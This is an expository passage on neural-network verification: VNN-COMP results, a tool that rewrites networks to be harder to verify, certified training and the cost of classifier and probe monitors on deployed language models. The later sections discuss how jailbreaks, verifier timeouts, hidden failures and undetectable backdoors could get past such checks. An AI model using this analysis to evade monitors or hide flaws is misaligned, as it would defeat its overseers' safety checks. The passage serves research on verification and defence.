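Suppose the output must stay below 0.5. The third unit is always on, so it simply outputs x₁ + 1. The weighted sums z of the other two range from −1 to 2, so the triangle relaxation gives ReLU(z) ≤ 2(z + 1)/3 for each. The search then goes as follows:

| Subproblem | Upper bound on f | Its largest value | Result |
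|---|---|---|---|
| No unit split | (x₁ + 1)/3 | 2/3 | Split the first unit |
| First unit off | (−x₁ − 2x₂ − 1)/3 | 1/3 | Safe |
| First unit on | (2x₁ + x₂ − 1)/3 | 2/3 | Split the second unit |
| First unit on, second on | x₁ − 1 | 0 | Safe |
| First unit on, second off | x₂ − 1 | 0 | Safe |

The finished proof has only three cases, though the three units have eight possible on/off patterns. The verifier never had to split the third unit, and when the first unit was off, one bound covered both states of the second. These reductions multiply in a large network, because each unit the verifier doesn't have to split halves the number of cases.

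Tools differ in what they split and how they use the results. PyRAT splits the input ranges on small problems and the units on larger ReLU networks. NeuralSAT uses a technique from satisfiability solvers. When it finds that a combination of on and off units is impossible, it records the reason so that the search doesn't fail for the same reason again.

### Competition results

Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the winning tool in the 2025 competition, solved 2,575 of the 2,699 instances in the main track, or 95%. The tool builds on the Beta-CROWN method for bounding subproblems on a graphics processor. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that it won again in 2026, solving 3,164 of 3,373 instances, or 94%. It proved 1,982 safe and found counterexamples for the other 1,182. The runner-up,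 Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

The teams could choose between three types of cloud computer with the same rental cost. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools ran on one with 32 virtual processors, 128 gigabytes of main memory and a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of its own. The people who propose a benchmark (a set of related instances) also set its time limits. The table shows five of the 24 benchmarks in the 2026 main track:

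| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs | Time limit per instance | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
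| ImageNet classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |

The overall success rate depends on which instances people submit. The tiny sentence classifiers make up almost a third of the instances, and without them α,β-CROWN's success rate falls from 94% to 91%. The CIFAR-100 and vision transformer benchmarks are harder than a random sample of images because their designers removed the instances that simple bound propagation could prove.

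Verifiers have become much faster on small networks. When ACAS Xu was new, verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within the 116-second limit, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of them. Verification is still far slower than running the network. A forward pass takes about 13,000 multiplications, which a single processor core can do in roughly ten microseconds, so it could run about 200,000 forward passes in two seconds.

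The competition gives no points for timeouts, crashes or an answer of "unknown", and its summary doesn't count them separately. We therefore can't tell how many of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN failed to solve in 2026 went unsolved for lack of memory.

Verifiers that are sound in theory can also give wrong answers because of bugs and rounding errors. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools received penalties for a wrong verdict or an invalid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which received one. Other errors may have gone unnoticed, since the organisers can refute a "safe" verdict only with a counterexample. A tool called ACT declared all 200 vision transformer instances safe, 77 more than α,β-CROWN could prove, and received full points because no one had a counterexample. The designers of the benchmark warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers, since they had removed most instances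 with known counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues want to eventually require proofs of safety.

### How far this is from a language model

Many developers don't publish the size of their best models, but Kimi K2, an open model from July 2025, has about a trillion weights. That is about 7,000 times as many as VGG16, the largest network in the competition, and over ten million times as many as the vision transformers. These transformers are also simpler than ordinary ones. They have two or three layers with three attention units each, and their designers replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify.

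In the competition's only language benchmark, the network being verified is a small classifier, not a language model. A separate model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the classifier, which has 128 hidden units, sorts these into two classes, for example to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The verifier checks the classifier on a box that contains the numbers for several rewordings of a sentence. Of the 1,080 boxes, 662 contained a counterexample. Many of these counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence, because a box also includes all the points between the rewordings. The proofs also don't cover rewordings whose numbers fall outside the box.

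### Why many instances are easy

One of the 2026 entries, SuperSimple, shows how much is possible without branch and bound. It runs an attack, then tries to prove safety by bound propagation, and gives up if neither works. It solved 1,551 instances, 46% of the total. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, little more than a quarter as many. In practice too, then, proving a network safe takes much more searching than proving it unsafe. (SuperSimple also received 14 penalties, all on one benchmark.)

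On a benchmark of malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million weights, SuperSimple proved 120 instances safe, and α,β-CROWN proved one more. Nearly all of these proofs therefore needed no splitting.

Small input regions are one reason. If each input can change by at most ε, a first-layer unit's weighted sum can change by at most ε times the total of its weights' absolute values. Suppose that total is 10 and the weighted sum for the original image is 3. With ε = 1/255, one brightness level, the weighted sum stays between 2.96 and 3.04, so the unit can't switch off. With ε = 0.5, it could fall to −2. In one benchmark, the property covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 instances, on networks with up to 7.4 million weights.

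The computation needed for verification depends less on the size of the network than on the number of units that can switch. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers, but some of its instances allow only one pixel to change.

A tool called ReluSplitter uses this to make verification harder without changing what a network computes. It rewrites the network so that units which never switched now can. One way to do this starts from the identity

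z = c + ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z),

which holds for every z and c. Suppose a unit's weighted sum z always lies between 2 and 6, so that the unit is always on. With c = 4, we can replace it with two units that both switch at z = 4. The output is the same, but the triangle relaxation becomes less precise. At z = 4, for example, it allows any value from 3 to 5 instead of exactly 4. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the ReluSplitter benchmark, which mixes original and rewritten networks. It solved all 120 instances of the 2026 version.

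### Training networks to be verifiable

Developers can also train a network so that its proofs are short. The usual method penalises loose bounds. For each training image, the program calculates one error from an attacked version of the image, which underestimates the worst possible error, and another from interval bounds over the image's whole neighbourhood, which overestimates it. Training reduces a weighted average of the two, which favours network weights that keep the intervals narrow.

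This makes the network less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional networks with a recent version of this method and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues give the results:

| Images and largest change per pixel | Network | Correct | Correct and certified | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
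| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Ordinary networks label about 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Training a network to withstand changes of up to 2/255 lowers this accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and training for 8/255 lowers it by nearly 40. The verifier can certify only some of the remaining correct answers.

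Some of the gap between correct and certified answers may exist because the verifier runs out of time. The wide network for 2/255 is more accurate than the standard one but has fewer certified answers, and the verifier timed out on 14.3% of its images. If the network were robust on all of those images, the certified share would be 74.6% instead of 60.3%. Kaulen concludes that exact verification is becoming a major bottleneck for this kind of training, since better networks are of limited use if no one can establish their guarantees in a reasonable time.

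The networks trained for 8/255 are easier to verify, with timeouts on only 1.3% of images, but they misclassify more than 40% of images. The 1,000-second limit would be far too long for most uses of a neighbourhood check at inference time, and these networks process images of only 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels.

### Monitors on deployed language models

Companies use classifiers to judge each request to a language model and each answer it gives. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a system for blocking jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers. One classifier reads the user's input and another reads the model's output. Both are separate language models, which Anthropic trained from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet to save computation.

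Together, the classifiers add 23.7% to the computation of the model they protect, assuming an efficient implementation, such as one that reuses work on text the classifier has already read. On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai, they raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. For a service with a million conversations a day, that would be about 3,800 more refusals a day.

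A monitor can need far less computation if it uses the model's internal values. A linear probe multiplies these values by learned weights, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 internal values per token after each layer, so a probe on one layer needs 4,096 multiplications per token. The model needs about eight billion, roughly two million times as many. The probe needs so few because the model has already done most of the computation needed to interpret the text.

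Both Anthropic and Google have put probes into service. The acknowledgements of *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credit a team at Google with adding them to deployed versions of its Gemini models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a follow-up from Anthropic, compares four systems:

- the earlier design, with separate classifiers for input and output;
- a single classifier that reads the whole exchange;
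- a cascade of two such classifiers;
- the production system, which starts with a linear probe and then combines a probe with a separate classifier.

The production system needed the least computation of the four and was also the hardest to break.

A cascade saves computation because its second stage runs only on exchanges the first stage flags. Suppose the second stage adds 23.7% to the computation for an exchange, as the classifiers of 2025 did, and the first stage flags 5% of exchanges. The average overhead is then about 1.2%, plus the tiny amount of computation used by the first-stage probe. The first stage can produce many false alarms because the second stage checks them, but a harmful exchange that the first stage misses never reaches the second.

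None of these monitors comes with a guarantee. The refusal figures describe ordinary traffic and don't measure how often attacks succeed. To measure that, Anthropic had people try to break each system and recorded how many serious vulnerabilities they found per thousand queries and how long this took. These results help compare systems, but they don't bound the success rate of an attacker who uses a method the testers didn't try.

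Low overheads don't contradict the lower bounds. The bounds for neighbourhood checks apply to checks that are always right about every nearby input, while these classifiers assess one exchange at a time and sometimes make mistakes. Ball and colleagues' impossibility result allows a few mistakes, but it covers only filters that are much faster than the model and have no access to its internal values.

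### Do worst-case bounds matter for trained networks?

One could object that worst-case bounds are irrelevant in practice. The networks in the hardness proofs encode logical formulas, and nobody trains such networks. Trained networks often have few units that can switch on or off near a given input, and developers can train them to have even fewer. Satisfiability is a precedent because it is NP-complete, yet modern solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with many thousands of variables.

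Verifiers can solve small versions of the networks from the proofs. One competition benchmark converts random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses into networks with one hidden layer. In 2026, four tools solved all 100 instances, each within about 100 seconds, although 100 variables have about 10³⁰ possible assignments. This is consistent with ETH, because the constant δ in its 2^(δn) bound could be small. With δ = 0.1, a formula with 100 variables would need about 1,000 steps, and one with 1,000 variables would need about 10³⁰.

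The competition is weaker evidence about networks in general, because people propose benchmarks that they expect at least some tools to solve, and the networks are thousands of times smaller than a large language model. ReluSplitter's developers also say that many existing instances don't distinguish good verifiers from bad ones because they are either too easy or too hard.

Defenders of the worst-case view can reply that safety checks often face an adversary, who can search for inputs on which the verifier runs out of time. For Kaulen's wide network, this happens on about one test image in seven even without a search. If the system rejects an input after a timeout, the attacker can only block the service or waste its computing time, but if it accepts the input, the attacker can bypass the check. Still, the presence of an adversary doesn't show that the worst-case bounds apply to a particular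 trained network. An attacker who can choose only the input is limited to that network's hard cases, and there may be few of them.

The reply is stronger when the adversary supplies the model. A supplier could use a method like ReluSplitter's to make a network slow to verify, or hide failures where ordinary tests won't find them. The competition includes a benchmark whose designers planted counterexamples that gradient attacks tend to miss. In 2026, SuperSimple's attack found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45 in 60 instances. So exact verification can still catch a supplier who hides failures this way in networks of 1.7 million weights. The cryptographic backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues are a greater threat, because under standard assumptions no efficient method can detect them.

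If a customer accepts only models that a verifier can prove safe within a fixed time, a dishonest supplier would gain nothing by making its network hard to verify. An honest supplier could train its network to meet this condition, with some loss of accuracy. This policy works for small controllers and image classifiers, but no current verifier could prove a language model safe, so the customer would have to reject every language model or accept one without proof.
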